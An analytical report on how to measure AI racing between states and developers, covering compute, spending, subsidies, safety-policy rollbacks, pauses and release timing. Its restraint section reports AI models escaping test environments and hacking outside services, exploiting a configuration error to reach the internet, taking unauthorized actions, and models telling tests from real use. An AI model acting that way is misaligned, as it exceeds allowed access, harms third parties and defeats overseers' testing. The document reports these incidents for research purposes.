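| United States | 72 percent of computing power supplied since 2022 | How much of it foreigners use |
| China | About 10 percent of supply, or perhaps 2.8 million H100-equivalents | Smuggled and rented chips, possibly by a factor of two |
| European Union | Less than 5 percent | Small sites that nobody reports |
| Gulf states | Part of the 5 percent outside the US, China and the EU | Which planned sites will open, and when |

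### Export controls and ordinary demand

A coder can't infer from China's 10 percent that its leaders are in less of a hurry than America's. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so China would have a low total even if its leaders wanted to race as fast as they could. China's own factories can't fill the gap. Epoch expects Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

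China's total also changes with American export policy. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that Washington approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though that figure doesn't show how many were delivered. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that one new American rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, giving Chinese laboratories about four times as much new computing power as China could make at home that year. If the chips arrived, China would appear to speed up sharply even if its government had made no new decision to race.

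The United States chooses the targets of its chip export controls partly on political grounds. The controls fall mainly on China and Russia, and in 2023 the United States extended them to countries in the Middle East. Most of these states are autocracies, so a study that measures racing by computing power will tend to find that autocracies race less, even if their leaders are just as eager to race as elected ones.

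With so few states, a column for export restrictions would nearly duplicate the column for regime type, so cases that don't fit this pattern are valuable. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) describes an American rule of July 2026 that lets two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, buy advanced chips without a licence until April 2027. A researcher could compare what they bought before and after the rule. However, the UAE is only one country, and a rush of orders could come from companies buying before the deadline.

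American totals have the opposite problem because they include a lot of ordinary business. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading AI laboratories. By Epoch's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and they use much of it for advertising, search and cloud services. The American total also includes chips in American data centers that foreign companies rent for routine tasks, such as sorting mail.

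Renting chips can also hide a country's effort. NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* cites a report that ByteDance had access to 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner. These chips would be counted under Malaysia if sorted by location and under the cloud company if sorted by ownership. Linking them to China would require a record of who uses them.

### Four ways to compare spending

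The simplest comparison is of total spending. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related items in 2026, against $102 billion for China's largest technology companies. Totals help in judging who could build a dangerous system first, but they are poor evidence of willingness to race, because a big economy with profitable companies will spend a lot on almost any technology.

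Dividing by GDP adjusts for the size of each economy. If American GDP is roughly $32 trillion and China's is $20 trillion, those companies spend about 2.4 percent of GDP in the United States and 0.5 percent in China. The American lead shrinks from more than 7:1 to a little under 5:1.

Small rich states can then overtake both. The National reports that the Abu Dhabi campus is expected to cost more than $30 billion, about 5 percent of one year's Emirati GDP, but the yearly share is only 1 percent if construction takes five years. The $30 billion may also exclude most of the chips. Pilz and colleagues project that hardware for a nine-gigawatt supercomputer in 2030 would cost $200 billion, which suggests more than $100 billion for a five-gigawatt campus.

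A third comparison is the share of its available chips that each state uses to train frontier models. A state that puts half of a limited supply into training may be trying harder than one that puts in a tenth of a huge supply. This comparison comes closest to measuring willingness and is the fairest for a country under export controls, but the data are poor. ChinaTalk's demand-side article estimates that Chinese developers need about 128,000 H100-equivalents for training, which is 5 percent of the 2.8 million chips that China may have but 23 percent of the 558,000 that its AI work needs at a minimum.

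A low share doesn't necessarily mean caution, either. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, apparently because they preferred domestic chips and distrusted American ones. A coder who saw only the unsold chips might record restraint, even though the government was trying to build an industry that no foreign power could cut off.

The most ambitious comparison sets a country's actual spending against its predicted spending. A researcher estimates what the country would normally spend, given its GDP, electricity supply and number of technology companies, and treats any spending above that as extra effort. If the estimate were $10 billion and the country spent $18 billion, the extra effort would be $8 billion.

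This method is weak because the gap includes the effects of every factor the researcher left out. If GDP were the only predictor and China spent at the American rate, its companies would spend about $480 billion in 2026. They are spending $102 billion, so the gap is nearly minus $380 billion. Export controls and a smaller cloud market explain part of that gap, so it can't all be read as restraint. Adding more predictors would help, but ten states are too few to support many of them, and the United States is so large that it would dominate any estimate of normal spending.

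A researcher can avoid some of these problems by comparing each state with its own past. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold worldwide has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A state that only doubles the computing power it adds from one year to the next is therefore falling behind the world trend. China and the United States are close by this kind of measure. Heffernan cites estimates that capital spending is growing by more than 80 percent a year at China's big technology companies and by about 76 percent at American ones.

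### Forms of public money

Companies mostly decide capital spending. Public money seems better suited to a study of governments, because officials had to approve it. But it comes in several forms, and only some have an obvious monetary value.

| Form | What the coder should enter | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Payments made | Governments announce more than they pay |
| Tax relief | Tax that companies didn't have to pay | Nobody knows the cost until companies file their taxes |
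| State equity fund | Money invested, with the expected return noted | The state may make a profit |
| Cheap loan | Interest saved, with the size of the loan noted | The full loan looks like a gift |
| Land and power | Discount from the market price | There may be no market price |
| Procurement | Any payment above the market price, or for faster work | Most of it buys ordinary services |

If a state bank lends a company $50 million at 3 percent when a commercial bank would charge 7 percent, the subsidy is the $2 million a year that the company saves in interest. The $50 million also matters, because a commercial bank might have refused to lend at all, and researchers studying racing want to know how much money the government directed toward AI. It makes sense to record both the subsidy and the loan amount.

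Some datasets avoid the problem by counting policies instead of money. Global Trade Alert, for example, records individual government measures. These records help date a decision, but a simple count ignores the size of each measure, just as a count of military disputes ignores the size of each dispute.

*Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy, 2022), a report from the think tank CSIS, estimates that China spent 1.73 percent of its GDP on industrial policy in 2019. The report compares China with seven other economies and counts several kinds of support, including direct subsidies, tax breaks and below-market credit. The Alliance for American Manufacturing, an industry group, quotes the report's dollar figures for China as $248 billion at market exchange rates and $407 billion after adjusting for lower prices there. In dollars, China spent more than twice as much as the United States.

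Later that year Kennedy changed some of the assumptions, and The Wire China reported that his new estimate was 4.9 percent of GDP, or $700 billion. Both estimates covered the same 2019 policies, and the increase alone was larger than the original estimate.

Official reports can't reliably show how much governments spend on subsidies. China reports its subsidies to the World Trade Organization, but the French research centre CEPII (2023) describes the list as patchy. Local governments probably pay most Chinese subsidies, but the list has included theirs only since 2018. A researcher who took these reports at face value would therefore record a jump in Chinese support in 2018 that was partly due to the change in reporting.

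*Red Ink* also covers every industry, including steel and cars, in a year before the current AI boom. Its method is useful, but its totals don't measure public spending on AI.

### Announced and spent

Programs specifically for AI are more relevant, though their best-known figures are usually for promised spending. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion Chinese fund for AI start-ups, along with subsidized computing power, state-backed laboratories and a national network to pool data centres. It also notes that private Chinese companies were investing tens of billions of dollars.

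| Program | Announced sum or target | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| China's fund for AI start-ups | $8.2 billion | The size of a state-led fund |
| South Korea's AI budget for 2026 | 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) | A government proposal to parliament |
| European Union's InvestAI | €200 billion | A target that includes private money |
| Abu Dhabi AI campus | Over $30 billion | The expected cost of a planned site |
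| Saudi Arabia's Humain | Over 6 gigawatts by 2034 | A target for capacity |
| Stargate in the United States | $100–500 billion | A private investment plan |

None of these figures records payments, so the dataset needs a separate column for money spent. For example, by August 2025 the US government had paid the chipmaker Intel $2.2 billion in grants under a 2022 law to support chip factories. It then used another $8.9 billion that it had already promised but not yet paid to buy Intel shares. A coder who added the original awards, the payments and the shareholding would count much of this money twice.

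Spending also lags behind decisions. A parliament may vote for a program in 2025 and pay for most of it in 2028, perhaps under another government. The vote is better evidence of when the state chose to speed up, while the payments show whether it carried out the plan. If the money is never spent, the coder should mark the program as unfulfilled.

### How the measure can choose the winner

Officials in state-led economies steer investment through subsidies, state banks and government funds, while private investors supply most of the capital in market economies. Whether a comparison counts public or private money can therefore determine which regime appears to be racing, regardless of what the money bought.

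Heffernan puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one, but notes that Chinese government funds complicate the comparison. China leads in public support for the chip industry, according to CSIS estimates for 2014 to 2023 reported by the Vietnamese site Index.vn. China spent $142 billion, South Korea $55 billion, the European Union $47 billion, the United States $39 billion, Japan $17.5 billion and Taiwan $16 billion.

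Even the ranking on subsidies changes when they are compared with GDP. China, an autocracy, has the largest total in dollars, but two democracies, South Korea and Taiwan, have larger totals relative to their economies. South Korea's total equals about 3 percent of its 2023 GDP, Taiwan's 2 percent, China's 0.8 percent and America's 0.1 percent.

| Measure | United States | China | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
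| Large companies' capital spending, 2026 | $764 billion | $102 billion | United States |
| The same, as a share of GDP | 2.4 percent | 0.5 percent | United States |
| Yearly growth of that spending | About 76 percent | Over 80 percent | China |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | United States |
| Support for the chip industry, 2014–2023 | $39 billion | $142 billion | China |
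| The same, compared with GDP in 2023 | 0.1 percent | 0.8 percent | China, but South Korea is above both |

Researchers could try to remove the bias by adding public and private money together, but this works only if they count each dollar once. If a company buys $100 million of chips with a $30 million grant, a $50 million loan from a state bank and $20 million of its own profits, its accounts show $100 million of capital spending and the government's accounts show $80 million of support. Adding the two gives $180 million, although the company bought only $100 million of chips.

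A company in a market economy that paid for the same chips with its own money would score $100 million. So the attempt to remove one bias creates another, which exaggerates spending in state-led economies. Recording the project's cost once, and then noting how much came from each source, solves this. Private money can also be counted twice. If a laboratory signs a contract to rent $10 billion of computing power and a cloud company buys the servers to supply it, only the spending on servers should count.

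Published totals rarely allow a reliable comparison between countries, as a crude sum shows. Adding *Red Ink*'s $248 billion for industrial policy to the projected $102 billion of capital spending gives China $350 billion. The same sum for the United States gives between $764 billion and $888 billion, since its industrial policy spending was less than half of China's. With Kennedy's revised estimate, China's total rises to $802 billion, about level with the United States. The sum mixes years and industries and probably counts some money twice, so it can't be used as an estimate of racing. But it shows that the result can depend on the less certain number, the estimate of China's industrial policy spending.

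Foreign ownership also complicates the comparison. Stargate UAE is on Emirati land, and G42's partners in it are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese company SoftBank. Its chips need American permission. Emirati money also goes into AI in the United States. EnterpriseAM reports that MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that Core42 is expanding data centres in New York and Minneapolis.

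*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates the country where a company has its headquarters from the country where it operates. Switzerland has nine positions in the AI supply chain by headquarters but only one by production, while Vietnam has one by headquarters and four by production. Liu and Turobov caution that neither link proves government control.

Each data centre should therefore have one entry, with separate columns for its location, owner, funders, main users and the government that licensed its chips. Researchers can then total the entries in different ways without counting any site twice. If the UAE appears to be racing when sites are grouped by location but not when they are grouped by user, researchers should report both results. They should also note any outside rule that could change the totals. According to The National, Donald Trump threatened in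 November 2026 to tax American companies that build data centres abroad. Such a tax could reduce the Gulf's computing power whatever its rulers decide.

Combining public and private spending is still better than using either alone, as long as the data come from individual projects. If only national totals are available, researchers should report the two separately and treat any difference between regimes that appears in only one of them as doubtful.

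### Spending and caution

Even perfect data on chips and spending wouldn't show whether a state had become any less cautious, since its budget can grow while every safety test stays in place. National totals also don't show whether the extra chips went to safety research.

Better company records would help a little. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies track whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research, and whether human oversight is keeping up. Other proposed measures include the number of researchers and how companies distribute computing power. The paper suggests that governments collect some of these figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Such totals could show a change in how an industry works, but not which company or government had decided to take more risk.

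A developer can use more computing power because it is being careful. If a company delays a model for three months to run more safety tests, the tests use chips that might otherwise have sat idle. A researcher who relied on chip use to measure racing would record the delay as racing.

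## Measuring lost caution through safety rollbacks and release timing

A government that cancels a safety rule, or a company that halves its testing time for a model, has usually become less cautious. Both acts have dates that a coder can record, so they are more direct evidence of accepted risk than chips or budgets. But the evidence depends on what each government and company chooses to publish, which differs greatly between regimes.

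### Recording withdrawn safeguards

A safety rollback is the weakening or withdrawal, on a known date, of a safeguard that a government or developer had adopted. The coder records five things about each rollback.

| Field | What the coder enters |
|---|---|
| Date | The day of the decision and the day the public learned of it |
| Actor | The government body or company that decided (the attribution rule then settles whether a company's act counts as its state's) |
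| Binding force | Law, government order, published company policy or informal promise |
| Relevance to catastrophic risk | High if the safeguard concerns very dangerous abilities in the most capable models, or loss of control over them; otherwise low |
| Rival cited | Whom the actor gave as a reason: a foreign state, another developer or nobody |

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. Biden's order had required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. It was binding and applied to the most capable models, so its relevance is high. Trump's order cancelled dozens of Biden's policies at once and didn't cite a foreign rival as the reason for cancelling this one. Three days later he signed another order that made America's "global AI dominance" a policy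 goal, again without naming a country. A coder may suspect he meant dominance over China, but should enter "nobody" as the rival and put the suspicion in a note.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. Because this change did not itself remove a safeguard, the coder should record it as a weakened promise, and add a second entry if OpenAI uses the clause.

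Anthropic made a larger change. The first version of its policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise with narrower ones. The company now promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. For now, "highly capable" means that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

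Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can already make a strong case of this kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. If Anthropic and two competitors are all about to build highly capable models and one competitor has weak protections, neither situation applies, so Anthropic has not promised to wait.

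The same document adds safeguards, including a public risk report every three to six months and outside review of some of those reports. It's better to enter each change separately, because a coder who made one entry for the whole document would have to decide whether the new reports make up for the lost pledge. The coder should work from the old and new texts, since announcements are less reliable because companies emphasize the improvements. Anthropic (2026), for example, introduced the revision as a way to reinforce what had worked and increase transparency. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July 8, and the coder should compare each with the version before it.

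Anthropic was unusually open about the role of competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this hasn't happened yet. Anthropic is referring to other AI developers and doesn't single out a foreign state.

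Two more cases come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had outside experts grade developers. The reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had also weakened its own. Both entries should stay provisional until the coder has compared the policies and found the dates of the changes.

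The European Union's rollback changed a law, but the duties it delayed have little to do with catastrophe. The National Law Review reported that an amendment to the AI Act took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Many of those duties would have started in August 2026. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. "High-risk" here mostly refers to uses such as hiring, lending and medical devices, and the Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

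| Date | Actor | What it weakened | Binding force | Relevance | Rival cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | US government | Reporting on large models and their safety tests | Government order | High | Nobody |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Safeguards that didn't depend on rivals | Company policy | High | Other developers |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic | Pledge to pause | Company policy | High | Other developers |
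| By June 2026 | Google DeepMind | Pledge to pause | Company policy | High | Unclear |
| By June 2026 | Meta | Pledge to pause | Company policy | High | Unclear |
| July 27, 2026 | European Union | Start date of high-risk duties | Law | Low | Nobody |

The relevance column also excludes some real reversals. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. These bans were published safeguards, but most of the changes would score low in a study of catastrophic AI, which leaves out ordinary military drones for the same reason.

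The actor did not give a foreign state as its reason in any of the four cases with a known answer. The table is therefore decent evidence that some actors became less cautious, but poor evidence that any state was racing. The last column also favours secretive companies, because the coder would have had to enter "nobody" if Anthropic had deleted its pledge without explanation.

### Restraint in 2026

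A restraint event is a dated decision to pause, delay or limit AI development or release, or to add safeguards to it. The same five fields work for restraint events, and there were many such events in 2026.

*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, August 7, 2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its new model because of what it might do in cyberattacks. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing its own model over such concerns. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration voluntarily, so the delay was the company's own decision.

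In an accident in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. On August 18, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that it had paused some of its training as a result. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, were still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

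Anthropic seemed to be carrying on as usual in August. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported on August 19 that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But on September 1, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also temporarily stopped some training and cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) called it the second leading laboratory to disclose a pause. A coder who finished work in August would have recorded a difference between the two companies that was partly due to when they told the public.

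Anthropic's pause in testing is also hard to classify. The company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after three incidents, and briefly stopped its own tests of them. The pause protects outsiders from a model that attacks the wrong target, but it interrupts a source of warnings about what the model can do. If a company releases a model without running the tests it suspended, the coder should record a rollback.

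OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training restarted on October 1, but OpenAI didn't announce this until October 23. During those three weeks, outsiders could reasonably have coded the pause as ongoing.

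The start date is also uncertain. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2, while the Press Trust of India had earlier given September 20. A missing zero could explain the difference, but the coder should keep both dates until someone confirms that. The restart came either 29 or 11 days after the incident.

The end of this pause isn't a rollback, because OpenAI had always presented the pause as temporary. It would count as one if OpenAI had dropped a condition it had set for restarting, but OpenAI instead added a safeguard by barring internet access during this training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to look for ways out of the new environment. Earlier in the year, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses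 in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified the fixes.

Reuters also reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

Governments supplied the other entries. In June, days after Anthropic released its new model Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it. The Future of Life Institute says that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. The department used an export-control directive and cited national security, so it may have been more worried about who could use the model than about how dangerous the model was. The order is therefore a doubtful case of restraint, and the coder should check whether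 the directive names a country.

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of AI developers. The White House accord of September 29 also covers audits, but nobody can enforce it in court. China's recent rules have strong legal force but little relevance to the most advanced AI. They require labels on AI-generated content and regulate chatbots that imitate people. Penalties under China's AI rules can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, but the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly deals with the risks of the most advanced AI.

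| Date (2026) | Actor | Restraint event | Binding force | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | US Commerce Department | Suspended Fable 5 | Government order | High, but motive unclear |
| By July | Illinois | Required independent audits | Law | High |
| July 15 | China | Regulated human-like chatbots | Regulation | Low |
| August 7 | OpenAI | Slowed Astra | Company decision | High |
| Disclosed August 18 | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks | Company decision | High |
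| Disclosed September 1 | Anthropic | Paused some training and cyber tests | Company decision | High |
| September, until October 1 | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models | Company decision | High |
| Reported September 28 | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Company decision | High |
| September 29 | US government and six companies | Signed the White House accord | Voluntary | High |

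The companies gave accidents or worrying capabilities as reasons for their own decisions, so the rival field for those five entries is "nobody".

A researcher who collected only rollbacks would record 2026 as a year when developers abandoned their pledges and Europe postponed its rules. The record would leave out OpenAI, which held back its models four times between August and October. Collecting only restraint events would instead miss the pledge Anthropic abandoned.

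Subtracting one count from the other would also be wrong, because a two-week pause doesn't cancel the permanent loss of a promise to pause. Axios pointed out in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or staging some releases, but that neither was stopping. Most of the companies' pauses also followed an accident, and pausing after an accident doesn't show the same caution as pausing at a warning sign. The two counts should therefore appear side by side, with a note giving the length and cause of each pause.

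### No commitment, no rollback

Observers can see an actor withdraw a safeguard only if the actor has published it. Suppose one company promises to test every model for eight weeks and later cuts this to six, while another has never promised anything and tests its models for three days. A count of rollbacks would include only the first company's change, making the second company look more cautious.

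This problem affects some regimes much more than others. The Future of Life Institute reviewed nine developers and found that all five American ones had published a safety framework, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in China and Mistral in France had not. The reviewers report that four of the five American developers have since weakened a pledge to pause, and that the three Chinese companies never had such a pledge.

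Nobody could have observed this kind of rollback at a Chinese company, however careless it was, so Fisher's exact test on these eight American and Chinese companies can't show that the American ones are less careful. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight had a rollback, and in five of them all four are American. This gives a one-sided p-value of 5/70, or 0.07, which a naive analyst could mistake for fairly good evidence of a difference in care.

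The same applies to governments. The United States could revoke an AI safety order in 2025 because it had issued one in 2023, whereas a state that never issued one had nothing to revoke.

The count will also rise as more actors make promises. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. If the number of promises doubles and companies break them at the same rate as before, we should expect about twice as many broken promises.

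Dividing rollbacks by the number of safeguards in force removes part of this bias. A company that withdraws two of its 20 published safeguards in a year has a rate of 10 percent. A company that withdraws one of its two safeguards has a rate of 50 percent, although it looks more cautious in a simple count of rollbacks. The rate is undefined for a company with no safeguards, so the coder should leave that cell blank. The method's weak point is the denominator, because one coder may count a policy as a single safeguard and another may split it into 20.

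Another option is to track the kinds of documents that matter in each country. The Future of Life Institute points out that voluntary commitments are common in the United States, while Chinese companies often prepare to meet draft laws and government standards before these take effect. A coder could therefore record each time officials weaken a draft. For example, China's regulators published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and softened several requirements in the final version that July. The same column would have to include American drafts that failed, such as the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

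### Scoring the safeguards that exist

Researchers can also measure how strong each developer's safeguards are at a given time, whether or not the developer promised them. The Future of Life Institute's index is the most useful recent source because it covers three Chinese companies. Seven outside experts read evidence collected up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six areas. They graded each company in the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged the grades into a score from 0 to 4.3.

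| Developer | Country | Overall score | Grade for assessing risks | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | 2.01 | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | No |
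| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D− | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | No |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74, so the United States now looks more careful than China even though it has had more rollbacks. Anthropic has both the best-known rollback and the highest score. These findings are consistent because a company can lower its standards and still have higher ones than its competitors.

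These scores alone are weak evidence about regimes, though. xAI scores lower than two of the Chinese companies, and the lowest-scoring company is from a democracy in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI laws. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is almost twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages. If a researcher used one company to represent each country, the choice of company could reverse the result.

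The scores also depend on openness, which is a bigger problem. The institute admits that it's difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice when companies control what they disclose. It sent each developer 35 questions, and only five developers answered, including one of the three Chinese companies. One of the 37 indicators records whether the company answered. Another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organized, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it's safe. A careful company that reports only to its government would do badly on both indicators.

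The institute tried to be fair to Chinese companies by giving its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules. This probably helped, but the institute says that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. A researcher who adds a separate score for the strictness of Chinese regulation will therefore count the same rules twice.

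Six of the nine companies received an F in what the institute calls existential safety, the area most relevant to catastrophe. They are the three Chinese companies plus Meta, xAI and Mistral. Grades this low can't show which of the six is the most careless, or whether any of them got worse.

Comparing editions of the index might reveal lost caution, even at companies with no commitments. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, xAI and DeepSeek both fell from a D to an F, while Meta rose from a D to a D+. But for the first time, xAI did not answer the survey, and the institute added two indicators and one reviewer, so it is impossible to tell how much of xAI's fall came from worse behaviour. The institute also gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text, so coders should use the numerical scores rather than the letter grades.

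A second rating would be a useful check only if it were independent. SaferAI, a research nonprofit, also assesses companies' published frameworks, but the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own framework grades. Agreement between the two would therefore be weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between independent ratings.

It's safer to skip the overall grades and code individual practices, such as whether a company tested a model for help with biological weapons before releasing it. The answers should be "yes", "no" or "unknown". In its grading sheets, the institute says it found no mention of such tests for the DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral models it examined. It reports that Z.ai released the same version of its model that the company had evaluated, but it has no details of the evaluation. A coder would mark all four models "unknown" unless there was evidence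 that the company hadn't done the tests.

### Four intervals around a release

A developer can become less careful without changing any policy, just by doing its checks faster, and the dates of each step before and after release can reveal this. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on March 1 and its staff start using it on March 10. Outside testers get access on April 1, the public gets the model on April 22, and the developer publishes its safety documentation on May 6.

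| Interval | In this example | What it might show |
|---|---|---|
| End of training to release | 52 days | Total time available for checks |
| Outside testers' access to release | 21 days | Time for independent checks |
| Release to safety documentation | 14 days | How long the public used the model without knowing the test results |
| Internal use to public release | 43 days | How long staff used a model that the public hadn't seen |

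In the first two rows, a shorter interval usually suggests less caution. A longer delay before the documentation appears is a bad sign. The last row is ambiguous, because staff might be testing the model carefully or already relying on it to build the next one.

The best-known evidence of shorter testing concerns OpenAI. The company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to check a newer OpenAI model, compared with six months for GPT-4. These testing times come from people involved rather than a full set of dates, and GPT-4 may have been an unusually slow case.

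Late documentation is easier to prove because the release and documentation dates are both public. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. xAI took about six weeks to publish documentation for Grok 4 that summer. Google called its first version experimental, so researchers coding the data have to decide in advance whether an experimental version counts as a release. It should count if the public could use it, since its dangers don't depend on the label.

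The 2026 evidence is most informative about internal use. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI is the only one of the nine developers to disclose how outside testing relates to its own use of a model. OpenAI indicated that outside testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. A study that measures from the public release would miss that period, and outsiders cannot measure any such period at the other eight companies.

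Anthropic's February 2026 policy leaves a similar gap. If the company decides that an internal model poses significant extra risks, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of them. It also asks outside reviewers to comment on its risk reports within 30 days of receiving them. Staff could therefore use a model for weeks before outsiders read about its dangers.

Some companies also change a model after testing it. The institute's sheets show that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai each released the version that had gone through the final safety evaluations. Google modified Gemini 3.1 Pro afterwards, though it described the changes. If a company tests for 50 days and then alters the model the day before release, the coder may learn little from the 50 days about the version people use. The coder should therefore record the date of the last substantial change as well as the end of training. The end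 of training is also becoming harder to date because, as Bengio and colleagues find, a growing share of improvement comes from refinements after the initial training.

State laws will soon make the documentation interval less useful. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model. A company that obeys will show no delay whether or not it is careful, so researchers will have to look at what the documents contain.

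"Release" can also refer to more than one date. OpenAI and Anthropic have given some models to selected partners first, so the coder should record both when the first outside customer got access and when the general public did. A company that gives partners access after two weeks and the public access after ten would look much faster if the coder used only the first date.

The data should also include models that are never released. Suppose a company releases three models after 30, 40 and 50 days, and shelves a fourth that has gone unreleased for 100 days so far. The average for the released models is 40 days. With the shelved model included, the average is at least 55 days and still rising. Statisticians call the fourth interval censored, because they know only its minimum length. A dataset that left out GPT-6.1 Astra because it has no release date would omit one of the most cautious decisions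 of the year.

### When speed and delay have other causes

A fast release may mean that testing has improved. Ten people testing a model for eight weeks do 80 person-weeks of work, while 30 people testing the next model for four weeks do 120. The testing period is halved, but the amount of testing rises by half. Companies can also release models faster by reusing tests, having AI systems run them overnight, or making small updates that need fewer new checks.

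Chan and colleagues argue that automating work with AI could free researchers to spend more time on oversight, but could also encourage companies to employ fewer people who understand the systems. They propose recording how researchers divide their time and checking afterwards how many errors human reviewers missed. An outsider could use those figures to tell whether a company had shortened its testing because the work was done or because it was in a hurry.

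A longer test does not always find more problems. Bengio and colleagues report that models have increasingly learned to tell a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed no matter how long testing lasts. The dataset should therefore record what the testers did as well as how long they took.

The fairest comparison is between a company's successive models of similar importance. If the company runs fewer tests in less time, it has probably accepted more risk, but if it runs the same tests in less time, technical progress is a better explanation.

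In China, a long interval before a model's release can be a misleading sign of caution. To register a public chatbot there, a company may have to file its algorithms and pass a security assessment. A national standard for generative AI describes how to do the assessment. The standard isn't binding by itself, but regulators use it to judge whether companies have met binding rules. Much of the assessment concerns what a chatbot says, including whether it produces politically forbidden content. A model's release could be delayed for months because of its answers about Chinese history, without anyone testing whether it could help someone build a weapon.

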